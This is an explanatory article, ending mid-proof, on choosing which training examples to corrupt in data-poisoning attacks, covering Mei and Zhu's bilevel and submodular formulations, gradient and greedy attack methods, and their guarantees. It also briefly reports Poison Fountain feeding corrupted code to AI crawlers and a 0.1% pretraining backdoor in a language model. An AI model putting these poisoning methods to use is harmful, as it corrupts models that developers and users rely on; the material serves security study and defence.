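# Submodular data-poisoning attacks: choosing which training examples to corrupt

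## Background: how training data can be used to attack a learner

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker changes some of the training examples, and the learning algorithm, working as designed, produces a model that serves the attacker's goals. Security researchers also call this a causative attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

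Most attackers can change only a few examples, so they have to choose which. Mei and Zhu (2015) showed in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* that for some learners this choice is a submodular problem, which roughly means that it has diminishing returns. A corrupted example never adds more to a large set of corrupted examples than it would have added to a smaller one. In these cases, repeatedly choosing the example that adds the most produces an attack within a guaranteed factor of the best possible one.

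### From a data set to a model

A learning algorithm takes in a data set and returns a model. For a spam filter, the data set is a collection of messages that someone has already labeled as spam or legitimate, and the model is a rule for sorting new messages. Changing the data set may change the rule.

Before learning begins, software turns each message into features, a list of numbers that describes it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) mentions several options for email: a 1 or a 0 for each word, showing whether the message contains it; the word's frequency compared with ordinary language; or counts of short character sequences. With the first option and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a message becomes a list x of 10,000 ones and zeros. Its label y is the right answer, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

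An attacker can exploit even the learner's choice of features. Barreno and colleagues take the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and reorder it as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A person would read the second version as friendly advice. A filter that records only which words are present converts both versions to the same list of ones and zeros, so training it on the second as legitimate mail teaches it to let the first through.

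A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to any x. Many classifiers first compute a score h(x) and then take its sign, so that a positive score means spam. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum,

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

with one weight per feature and a constant b. The product y·h(x) is the example's margin, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. Suppose the weights are 1 for "buy", 0.5 for "watch" and −2 for "meeting", with b = 0. A spam message that contains "buy" and "watch" scores 1.5, and its margin is 1.5. Relabel it as legitimate and the margin drops to −1.5, although the text of the message and the classifier are the same as before.

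Training means finding weights that give good margins across the data set. A loss function φ puts a number on how badly the classifier does on each example, and two are standard:

hinge loss: φ(y, h(x)) = max(0, 1 − y·h(x))

logistic loss: φ(y, h(x)) = log(1 + exp(−y·h(x)))

At a margin of 1.5 the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss about 0.20. At −1.5 they are 2.5 and about 1.70. Given n examples, the learner picks the h that minimizes

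(1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)) + Ω(h).

The last term is the regularizer, a penalty on complicated models, often a constant times the sum of the squared weights. It discourages the learner from fitting chance patterns in the data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, suggested regularization as a defence against poisoning too, because a strong penalty makes the learner depend less on the exact data. The drawback is that honest examples also lose influence.

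Poisoning works because each example contributes one term to the sum in the formula, and the attacker's terms count in the same way as the rest. A single relabelled message with a loss of 2.5 can outweigh many well-classified messages with losses near zero, so training shifts the weights to reduce that loss.

Mei and Zhu's attacks target three learners. Logistic regression combines a linear score with the logistic loss and converts the score into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + exp(−h(x))). The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss instead and favors a boundary that leaves a wide gap between the two classes. Examples with a margin above 1 add nothing to this loss, so the boundary depends on the examples near it or on the wrong side of it.

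The one-nearest-neighbour classifier (1NN) has no weights and no training objective. It stores the training set and gives each new message the label of the closest stored example. If D⁺ is the stored spam, D⁻ is the stored legitimate mail, and d(x, Z) is the distance from x to the nearest member of a set Z, then 1NN labels x as spam when d(x, D⁺) < d(x, D⁻). One planted example therefore determines the label of every message closer to it than to any other training example.

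### Attacks before and after training

All of these learners assume that future messages will resemble past ones. Researchers call this assumption stationarity. An attacker can break it by changing either the data the learner trains on or the inputs the trained model receives.

In their 2006 taxonomy, Barreno and colleagues separated causative attacks, which alter the training process through the data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the learner or analyse it offline. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses "poisoning" for attacks during training and "evasion" for attacks that modify an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. The two taxonomies overlap but don't match exactly, because NIST puts attempts to extract information from a model in a separate class, privacy attacks. NIST also reserves "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker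 controls part of the training data, as opposed to the model's parameters.

A spammer can evade a filter by misspelling telltale words. The spammer can also poison the filter by sending it harmless-looking messages ahead of a campaign, so that it learns to associate their vocabulary with legitimate mail. Poisoning is slower, and it fails if the filter does not retrain on those messages before the campaign starts.

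Attackers also differ in what they want. Barreno and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks, which get harmful input accepted, from availability attacks, which stop the system from doing its normal work. In 2006 they counted any flood of errors that made the system unusable as an availability attack. By 2010 they had narrowed the term to denial of service, usually by causing the system to block legitimate input (false positives). They also place both kinds of attack on a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate, depending on how specific the aim is. A poisoner might train a spam filter to pass one planned message, or any of several variants of it. Another might train it to block one particular message, or most ordinary mail.

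Researchers demonstrated the last of these against a spam filter in 2008. They wrote recognizable spam that also contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and training on these messages made the filter treat ordinary words as a sign of spam.

Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks more simply. Availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen ones. They add backdoor poisoning, in which the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a trigger that the attacker picked. Under these definitions, training a filter to block one particular message is targeted poisoning, whereas Barreno and colleagues would call it an availability attack. Operators can usually detect general damage from the accuracy figures they already monitor, but Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging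 to defend against". Their terms may change, as NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

### Four ways to change a training set

Mei and Zhu allow an attacker to add examples, remove them, change their labels or change their features. To compare these four attacks, suppose a spam filter's only feature is whether a message contains the word "watch", and that ten training messages contain it, nine spam and one legitimate. Logistic regression without a regularizer gives every message with that word a score equal to the log of the odds, log(9/1) ≈ 2.20, and so classifies it as spam. An attacker who wants such messages delivered has to make legitimate examples the majority of the training messages that contain the word.

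- Adding nine legitimate messages that contain "watch" makes the count nine against ten and brings the score down to about −0.11. This is the easiest change for an outsider. Anyone can send email, and anyone with a website can publish text that a company may later collect.
- Removing all nine spam messages leaves only the legitimate one. Eight removals would produce a tie. Deletion normally takes access to the stored data or some control over how it is gathered.
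- Flipping labels is the most economical change here. Five flips from spam to legitimate are enough, because each one takes an example from one side and gives it to the other. The people best placed to do it are those who supply the labels, such as hired annotators or users who report spam.
- Editing features takes nine changes again: striking "watch" from the spam, writing it into other legitimate messages, or some of both. Attackers can shape examples that they send themselves, though not always completely. Barreno and colleagues point out that routers may alter network packets on the way, along with their timing and order.

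An attacker often controls only one part of a training example. Careful hand labelling, for instance, can prevent the attacker from choosing the label. In malware detection, attackers can submit files to services that share threat data, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. NIST calls poisoning without control over the labels clean-label poisoning. It is harder than the attack in the one-word example, where the attacker assumed that the nine added messages would enter the training set labelled as legitimate.

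Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but they list documented cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day, after users' messages had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify it. All three systems kept updating on outside material, so the attackers could start after release.

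Poison Fountain, a more openly hostile project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the data as code with logic errors and other bugs, in a supply that the project calls practically endless. The group writes on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies. In the terms above, this is an indiscriminate attack that adds examples. It is unclear whether it does any damage, because that depends on how many site owners take part and whether the companies can filter the material out. Small amounts of poison can matter, at least when they are designed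 for a specific purpose. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers an experiment in which corrupting 0.1% of a language model's pretraining text planted a backdoor that survived later training on clean data.

### Which changes to make

Poison Fountain relies on volume. An attacker who can make only a few changes has to rely on picking them well.

Barreno and colleagues describe a 1993 result by Kearns and Li about a learner that must, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is at most ε. An attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent this whenever β ≥ ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% of the data for an error rate of 5%. A defender can use this worst-case bound to estimate how much contamination to fear, but it doesn't help an attacker decide which examples to corrupt.

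In the one-word filter that decision is trivial, since flipping any five of the nine spam labels works. Real messages contain many words, so each message affects many weights. With 1,000 training messages there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten labels, and properly checking each one requires retraining the learner. Ranking flips individually and taking the top ten is quicker but ignores how they interact. In the one-word filter, the first flip lowers the score by 0.81 and the second by only 0.54. If the attacker cares only about whether the message gets through, and a tie counts as spam, the first four flips achieve nothing and the fifth gets the message through. The value of a change therefore depends on which other changes the attacker makes and how the attacker measures success.

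Mei and Zhu note that some versions of the problem are NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of such a problem exactly in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An attacker who can make only a limited number of changes therefore has to work out which ones to choose and how close a fast method can get to the best choice.

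## The attacker's problem: a goal, a cost and a budget

Before choosing which examples to corrupt, an attacker has to define success and put a price on changes. Mei and Zhu do both in one formula. Let D₀ be the clean set, the training data before the attack, and let D be the poisoned set that replaces it. From D the learner produces a model θ̂(D). The attacker solves

min loss(D) + effort(D), over all D in 𝔻,

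where 𝔻 contains every data set that the attacker is able to produce. For someone who can only flip labels, 𝔻 consists of all the relabellings of D₀. The attack loss, loss(D), is low when θ̂(D) is the kind of model the attacker wants. The effort is the cost of turning D₀ into D, which may stand for labour or for the risk of detection.

### Goals and costs

In an attractive attack, the attacker has a particular target model θ* in mind and measures the distance to it:

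loss(D) = ‖θ̂(D) − θ*‖.

In Mei and Zhu's example, one feature of the data records whether a person received a vaccine. The attacker picks a θ* that reverses the sign of the vaccine's weight and leaves the other weights unchanged. An expert who reads the learned weights would then draw the opposite conclusion about the vaccine.

In a repulsive attack, any model will do if it is far from the one that the learner would have produced from clean data:

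loss(D) = −‖θ̂(D) − θ̂(D₀)‖.

Two models with very different weights may still classify most inputs alike, so Mei and Zhu also define a repulsive loss based on behaviour. This loss is the proportion of future inputs on which the two models agree.

The simplest effort function counts the examples that are in D or D₀ but not in both. An added or removed example counts as 1, and a flipped label counts as 2 because it removes the old version of the example and adds a new one. For numerical edits, the attacker can add up the squared changes instead. To impose a strict budget L, the effort function can be zero when such a measure is at most L and infinite otherwise. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses such a budget. Its attacker alters the recorded outcomes of real data points, within a total allowance, to make a regression model as inaccurate as possible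 on separate clean data.

The one-word spam filter shows how the cost affects the attack. With nine spam messages and one legitimate one, "watch" starts with a weight of 2.20. Suppose the attacker wants to change the weight to −2.20 and can flip spam labels at a fixed cost per label.

| Labels flipped | Learned weight | Attack loss | Loss + effort at 0.5 per flip | Loss + effort at 0.6 per flip |
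|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 3.58 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.04 | 4.04 | 4.24 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 1.79 | 4.29 | 4.79 |
| 8 | −2.20 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.80 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per flipped label, the best attack flips eight labels and reaches the target exactly. Raising the penalty to 0.6 reduces the best attack to one flip, and the filter works much as before. A repulsive attacker with no budget would flip all nine labels, and if there were no regularizer, the weight would fall without limit.

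### An optimization inside an optimization

In the one-word filter, a formula gives the learned weight directly. Most learners have no such formula and find θ̂(D) by solving an optimization problem, so the attacker's problem contains the learner's problem. This is called a bilevel problem. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as the leader and the learner as the follower. The attacker fixes the data first and has to anticipate the learner's response, which is the model that best fits those data.

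The learner's response has to be unique, because if several models fit the data equally well, the attacker can't tell which one the learner will return. In linear and logistic regression, a penalty on squared weights ensures there is exactly one best model.

### The attacker as a teacher

Mei and Zhu's framework comes from machine teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines this as the problem of finding an optimal training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Two years earlier, *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) posed it as a balance between the learner's future loss and the teacher's effort. In a poisoning attack, the attacker is a teacher with a hostile aim and the victim is an unwitting student.

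Teaching can take very little data. Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, with negative points below it and positive points above. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of locating it to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random labelled points, or about ten if it can choose which points to ask about, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, however small the permitted error. An attacker usually has a harder job than this teacher, because the honest examples in D₀ still influence the learner.

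The right lesson depends on the learner. Take one that fits a line y = θx, and let the target slope be 1. Ordinary least squares learns this slope from the single example x = 1, y = 1. Ridge regression adds a penalty λθ², which shrinks the slope, and from one example it learns

θ = xy/(x² + λ).

With λ = 1, the learner fits a slope of only 1/2 to the example x = 1, y = 1, so the teacher has to exaggerate and present y = 2 to get a slope of 1. If the learner's λ is actually 2, the exaggerated example produces a slope of 2/3.

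### Following the gradient

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (AAAI 2015), Mei and Zhu showed how to search for D for a large family of learners without trying data sets one by one. Their method requires edits that can be arbitrarily small, such as changes to numerical features, and a convex training objective, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

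At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero in every direction, and a convex objective is flat nowhere else. The attacker can therefore recognize the learned model by checking the slope. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this check to training problems with constraints, such as the SVM's. Mei and Zhu replace the inner optimization with these conditions, which turns "θ is the best model for D" into a set of equations, f(D, θ) = 0. For logistic regression with the regularizer (μ/2)‖w‖², the equations for the weights are

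μw = Σᵢ (1 − σ(yᵢh(xᵢ))) yᵢxᵢ, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)).

Each example contributes its feature list, multiplied by the sign of its label, in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. At the learned weights, the sum of these contributions exactly balances the regularizer.

These equations also determine how the model responds to a small edit. When D changes, θ has to change in such a way that f stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a derivative:

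dθ/dD = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D).

In the ridge example, f = x(xθ − y) + λθ. The derivative of f is x² + λ with respect to θ and −x with respect to y, so the learned slope rises by x/(x² + λ) for each unit added to y. When x = λ = 1, this rate is 1/2, so the teacher has to raise y from 1 to 2 to raise the slope from 1/2 to 1.

The attacker multiplies this derivative by the derivative of the attack loss, adds the derivative of the effort, and changes the data by a small step in the direction that lowers the sum of loss and effort. If the edited data fall outside 𝔻, the attacker moves them to the nearest allowed point. The attacker then retrains the learner and repeats. Because larger edits take more effort, the attacker usually stops short of the target. If the ridge attacker's loss is half the squared distance from a slope of 1, and the effort is 0.05 times the squared change in y, the best choice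 is y ≈ 1.71, which gives the learner a slope of about 0.86.

The method can miss attacks. A small edit to an example whose margin is well above 1 does not change an SVM, so the gradient for that example is zero. A large edit could still move the boundary, but gradient steps would never find it. Neural networks pose a more basic problem. Their training objectives are not convex, so the conditions can hold at models that the learner would not return.

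### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tried the method on an SVM trained on 1,600 wines, each with eleven measured features and a label for good or poor quality. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that mattered. Mei and Zhu created the target model by training a second SVM on labels that depended only on whether a wine's alcohol content was above average. The attack then edited the wines' features, mostly their alcohol values, until the learned weights matched the target, at an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest point that the target model classified with zero hinge loss, also matched the target, but at an effort of 515.

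The spam experiment used logistic regression on 4,601 emails, and the attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from every email would take an effort of 390, but the gradient attack took only 232. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail, so the word stayed in the data but no longer helped tell the two apart.

In both experiments the attacker could edit every training example, which few real attackers can do. The comparisons show only that the method beats crude alternatives. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that Mei and Zhu did not certify their logistic regression attack as the best possible.

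Costa and colleagues used the same optimality conditions for an attacker who adds examples with preset labels and chooses their features to maximize the model's loss on the clean data. On seven of their eight data sets, a local search from five random starting points found good attacks in less than a second on average. Adding poison equal to 5% of the training set lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on spam, but by only about one point on stock-market data that the clean model could barely predict. Proving that no stronger attack exists remained much harder, even though their reformulation gave a global solver tighter limits on the possible damage within an hour per problem.

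Mei and Zhu's third experiment, which has an exact solution, uses the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the record falls by about 0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants to alter the day counts so that the line no longer falls, with as little effort as possible.

A change of δₜ days in year t changes the fitted slope by (t − 1950)δₜ/85,850, where 85,850 is the sum of the squared distances from 1950. Years near either end therefore have the most influence. If effort is the sum of squared changes, large changes take disproportionately more effort, and the solution requiring the least effort is δₜ = 0.1(t − 1950). The attacker tilts the whole record around its midpoint, subtracting five days from the 1900 value and adding five to the 2000 value.

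If effort is the sum of absolute changes, a day of change counts the same in any year, so the attacker makes the whole change in the year with the most influence. Adding about 172 days to the figure for 2000 flattens the line without changing any other year. This attack alters fewer days in total than the tilt, 172 against 255, but anyone who plots the data will see it, so total days is a poor measure of effort for an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts check such extreme points.

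### What the attacker has to know

The gradient method uses information that an outsider may lack. Its equations depend on the learner's loss function and regularizer, and its derivatives depend on the training examples. In the wine experiment, the attacker also knew the SVM's regularization setting. Mei and Zhu concede that full knowledge of the algorithm is "a strong assumption" and treat it as a starting point.

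An attacker who is somewhat wrong about the algorithm may still do damage. The ridge teacher with the wrong λ, for example, still taught a slope of 2/3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a teacher who is unsure of λ could ask the learner for predictions and infer λ from them. A teacher who knows nothing about the algorithm can still try different data sets and observe the results. In slides for the 2015 paper, Zhu says a "good enough" model of the student is fine, even when the student is human. People who learned from examples chosen with a simplified model of human memory scored 72.5% on a categorization test, compared with 69.8% for those who learned from random examples.

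Not knowing the data can be a greater handicap. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) compared two attackers who both know the algorithm and the distribution of the training data. Unlike the data-oblivious attacker, the data-aware attacker also sees the actual training examples before adding poison. The learner is LASSO, a kind of linear regression that selects a few relevant features by setting many weights to exactly zero. An attack succeeds if it changes which features LASSO selects.

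Deng and colleagues proved that a data-aware attacker's advantage over data-oblivious attackers can be almost arbitrarily large. For any number k of poisoned examples of limited size, and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, such as 1% and 99%, there is a problem in which every data-oblivious attacker succeeds with probability at most ε₁ and some data-aware attacker succeeds with probability at least ε₂. The proof relies on the fact that, among a huge number of irrelevant features, one will probably match the outcome in the training sample so well by chance that k poisoned examples can make LASSO select it. A data-aware attacker can look for this feature. A data-oblivious attacker can't tell the irrelevant features apart, and the limit on the size of the poison prevents it from attacking all of them at once.

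The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on two gene data sets, each with thousands of features and fewer than 200 people, an attacker who saw half of the data still could not identify the most vulnerable feature. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, a much smaller share of the data was enough to help.

They also found that, for a simple linear classifier, adding poison equal to a fraction ε of the data lets a data-aware attacker increase the error in proportion to ε, while a data-oblivious attacker increases it by at most on the order of ε² on average. With 10% poison, that is roughly 10% against 1%, ignoring constants. Deleting examples blindly is weaker still, because the learner keeps a smaller but uncorrupted sample.

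Deng and colleagues classify bilevel attacks as data-aware. An attacker can flip labels at random without access to the training set, but needs access to choose the best flips. Mei and Zhu's attacks therefore suit an insider, or someone who targets a model trained on public data. Defenders may still want to assume a well-informed attacker, since a guarantee against that attacker also holds against less informed ones who make the same kinds of changes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further than Mei and Zhu by assuming that the attacker knows the model's parameters at every step of training.

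### Discrete choices

A label is either +1 or −1, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount. Adding or removing an example is all-or-nothing too. Mei and Zhu's AAAI paper leaves discrete attacks, including label changes, for future work.

One workaround is to allow fractional changes and round them at the end. In the one-word filter, let each spam message count as 1 − t of a spam message and t of a legitimate one. Suppose the attacker wants a weight of −0.41, which takes five flips. The nine spam messages are identical to the filter, so they all have the same gradient, and t rises equally for all nine until it reaches 5/9. These fractions add up to five flips but don't show which five messages to flip, so rounding flips all nine. If the attacker wants a weight of zero, which takes four flips, t stops at 4/9 and rounding flips none.

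Guedes-Ayala and colleagues criticize this kind of rounding in attacks on regression models. Many data sets have categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house, and earlier attacks treated the categories as numbers and rounded the result. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead gave each category its own variable, which must be 0 or 1, and produced larger prediction errors than the previous benchmark attack on every data set they tried. They had to use a heuristic. According to Costa and colleagues, the exact version could be solved only for toy examples.

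The problem would still be hard with better rounding. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems include set cover and subset sum, which are both NP-hard. Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and an attacker faces much the same question when changes of different sizes must add up to an exact target. They suggest general-purpose integer solvers when the teaching set is small, and approximation algorithms that exploit submodularity for some other problems.

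## Submodularity and what the greedy algorithm guarantees

An attacker who chooses among discrete changes can list them all in advance. If the training set has 1,000 messages and the attacker can only flip labels, the list V has 1,000 entries, and an attack is a subset S of V. A set function f assigns a number f(S) to every subset. Here f(S) measures how well the attack works, such as how much the changes in S lower the attack loss, so the attacker wants it to be large.

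The marginal gain of a change v is what it adds to the changes already in S:

f(v | S) = f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S).

A set function is monotone if no marginal gain is ever negative, so that a larger set is never worth less than a smaller one inside it. It is modular, or additive, if v has the same gain whatever else is in S. It is submodular if v's gain never rises as the set grows:

f(v | S) ≥ f(v | T) whenever S is contained in T and v is not in T.

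### Sensors with overlapping areas

Coverage is the standard example of submodularity. Suppose a building has twelve rooms and three possible sensors. Sensor A watches rooms 1 to 6, B watches rooms 7 to 12, and C watches rooms 3 to 9. Let f(S) be the number of rooms that at least one sensor in S watches. A adds six rooms on its own, but only rooms 1 and 2 if C is already in place.

All coverage functions are monotone and submodular. A sensor's gain is the number of rooms it watches that no sensor in S already watches, and enlarging S can only reduce that number. The function is still monotone and submodular if some rooms matter more than others. If no two sensors watch the same room, it is modular. Subtracting a rent for each sensor would keep the function submodular, but it might no longer be monotone, because a sensor that mostly duplicates others could cost more than it adds.

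If an attacker measures success by the fall in the score, the objective is not submodular, even in the one-word spam filter. The first four flips lower the score by 0.81, 0.54, 0.44 and 0.41, so the objective looks submodular at first. But the fifth flip lowers it by 0.41 again, and the next three lower it by 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81.

### A second form of the definition

Mei and Zhu define submodularity with an inequality about two sets instead of one element:

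f(X) + f(Y) ≥ f(X ∪ Y) + f(X ∩ Y).

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020) give both forms in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* and note that they are equivalent. Each follows from the other in a few lines.

To get diminishing returns from the two-set inequality, take S inside T and v outside T, and set X = S ∪ {v} and Y = T. The union is T ∪ {v} and the intersection is S, so the inequality becomes f(S ∪ {v}) + f(T) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) + f(S). Moving f(S) to the left and f(T) to the right gives f(v | S) ≥ f(v | T).

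For the other direction, suppose we add the elements of X that are not in Y one at a time, in the same order, to both X ∩ Y and Y. The first set stays contained in the second, so by diminishing returns each element increases f by at least as much when added to the first. The first set ends as X and the second as X ∪ Y. Summing the gains gives f(X) − f(X ∩ Y) ≥ f(X ∪ Y) − f(Y), which is the two-set inequality rearranged. For a modular function the two sides are equal.

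### Why the best set is hard to find

The attacker wants the set of changes with the highest value among those whose total cost is at most the budget L. If f is modular and all changes cost the same, the attacker can rank the changes by gain and take as many from the top as the budget allows. The problem becomes NP-hard if the gains overlap or the costs differ.

Overlap can make the best set of choices hard to find, even when each item is covered by only two of them. Suppose guards are posted at the junctions of a building's corridors, and each guard sees every corridor that meets there, so each corridor is visible from only two junctions. Deciding whether k guards can watch all the corridors is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Finding the k posts that cover the most corridors is at least as hard, because counting the corridors they cover would show whether k guards are enough.

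Unequal costs make the best set hard to find even when items' gains don't overlap. If every item's gain equals its cost, the best set comes closest to using up the budget, and finding it solves the subset sum problem.

### Equal costs: at least 63% of the best

The greedy algorithm starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the element with the highest marginal gain. If the budget allows two sensors, it first picks C, which watches seven rooms, and then B, which adds three. Together they cover ten rooms, while A and B would cover all twelve.

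Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, proved that greedy can't do much worse than this. If f is monotone and submodular, the empty set has value zero, and the only constraint is a limit of k elements, greedy reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The proof tracks the gap between greedy's value and the best value. Let O be a best set of k elements and Sᵢ the greedy set after i steps.

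1. Add the elements of O to Sᵢ one at a time. The result is worth at least f(O), because f is monotone. Each element o adds at most its present gain f(o | Sᵢ), because f is submodular. So f(O) − f(Sᵢ) is at most the sum of the gains f(o | Sᵢ) over all o in O.
2. That sum has at most k terms, so at least one element of O has a gain of 1/k of the gap or more. Greedy adds the element with the highest gain of all, so its next step closes at least 1/k of the gap.
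3. The gap starts at f(O) and shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − 1/k at each step. After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ f(O).
4. For every k, (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is less than 1/e. The gap is therefore less than f(O)/e, and greedy has the rest.

For two elements the guarantee is 1 − (1/2)², or 75%, and for ten it is about 65%. In the building example, greedy can land on exactly 75% if C watches only rooms 4 to 9. All three sensors then cover six rooms each, so greedy may pick C first. Either remaining sensor adds three more rooms, for a total of nine out of twelve.

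The third step of the proof also holds when greedy selects more than k elements. With 2k elements, greedy achieves at least 86% of the value of the best k elements, and with 3k elements, at least 95%. An attacker who can corrupt extra examples can therefore make up most of greedy's shortfall relative to the best k.

The greedy algorithm takes far less computation than evaluating every possible set. To choose ten flips among 1,000, it evaluates f 9,955 times. Submodularity can reduce the work further. Because gains never rise, an element's gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now, so the algorithm can skip any element whose old gain is below the best current one.

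A more thorough algorithm could guarantee slightly more. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied algorithms that try every possible set of q starting elements and complete each one greedily. When choosing ten elements, trying every single starting element raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, but takes on the order of n times as much computation, where n is the number of elements available. They proved that no algorithm limited to a similar number of computations can guarantee more. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021) point out in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* that 1 − 1/e is the best ratio possible in polynomial time for an algorithm that can access f only by evaluating it on sets. For coverage functions, it is the best ratio possible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

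These are worst-case figures, and greedy often does much better. The first step of the proof gives a way to check, because the best value is at most f(Sᵢ) plus the k largest gains still available. In the original building, after greedy has taken C, this limit is 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 rooms, so the ten rooms it ends with are at least 83% of the optimum. Leskovec and colleagues had earlier developed a version that allows for unequal costs and applied it to the final greedy set. Tang and colleagues tightened the limit by computing it at every stage of greedy and keeping the lowest value. They tested this on a marketing problem, choosing which users of four large social networks to pay so that a message spreads widely, and could usually show that greedy had reached more than 90% of the optimum. A defender can use the same kind of limit to bound the damage an attacker could do.

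All this depends on recomputing the gains after each choice. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, a 2026 workshop submission, uses groups of duplicates to prove that ranking examples once by a fixed score can fail badly, even when f is monotone and submodular. Suppose ten identical examples are worth 1 together, because any one of them has the full effect and the others add nothing. Each of ten more groups, also made up of ten identical examples, is worth 0.99. The Shapley score, a common measure that averages an example's gain over every order in which the examples could arrive, is 0.1 for each example in the first group and 0.099 for the rest. The ten highest-scoring examples therefore all come from the first group and have a combined value of 1. Greedy takes one example from each of ten groups and gets 9.91.

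### Unequal costs: a missing step

When costs differ, the natural rule, which Mei and Zhu give, is to add the element with the highest gain per unit of cost, but it can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 10, item A has a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, and item B has a gain of 10 and a cost of 10. A gains 2 per unit of cost and B only 1, so the greedy algorithm picks A, which leaves too little budget for B. Its total gain is 2, while the optimum is 10. With 1,000 in place of every 10, it reaches only 0.2% of the optimum, so the rule on its own guarantees no fixed fraction of the optimum.

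Ignoring costs is no better. With a budget of 10, the greedy algorithm would choose an item with a gain of 11 and a cost of 10 over ten items that each have a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, so the attacker would gain 11 out of a possible 100.

The usual fix is to compare the greedy set with the best single item that fits the budget and return whichever has the higher value. In the first example this returns B, which is optimal. Mei and Zhu leave out the comparison but still claim that the result is at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the optimum. As written, the claim is false, because the greedy set reaches only 20% of the optimum in the example with A and B. They cite a 2010 paper by Lin and Bilmes on summarizing documents, which analyses the version with the comparison.

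*The budgeted maximum coverage problem* (Khuller, Moss and Naor, 1999) first stated the 39% figure, for coverage, and Lin and Bilmes extended it to all monotone submodular functions. According to Kulik and colleagues, both proofs were flawed, but Tang and colleagues supplied a valid one. A short argument from their inequalities follows.

Scale costs and values so that the budget and the best value are both 1, and let a be the value of the final answer. Let Q be the greedy set, with cost q, when greedy first skips an element o of the best set because o no longer fits. (If this never happens, greedy ends up with the whole best set.)

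- Up to that moment the equal-cost argument still applies, except that an element of cost c now closes at least a fraction c of the gap. This gives f(Q) ≥ 1 − e^(−q). If q is at least 1/2, greedy has already reached 1 − 1/√e.
- If q is less than 1/2, then o costs more than 1 − q, so the rest of the best set, R, costs less than q. The single item o is worth at most a, so R would add at least 1 − f(Q) − a to Q.
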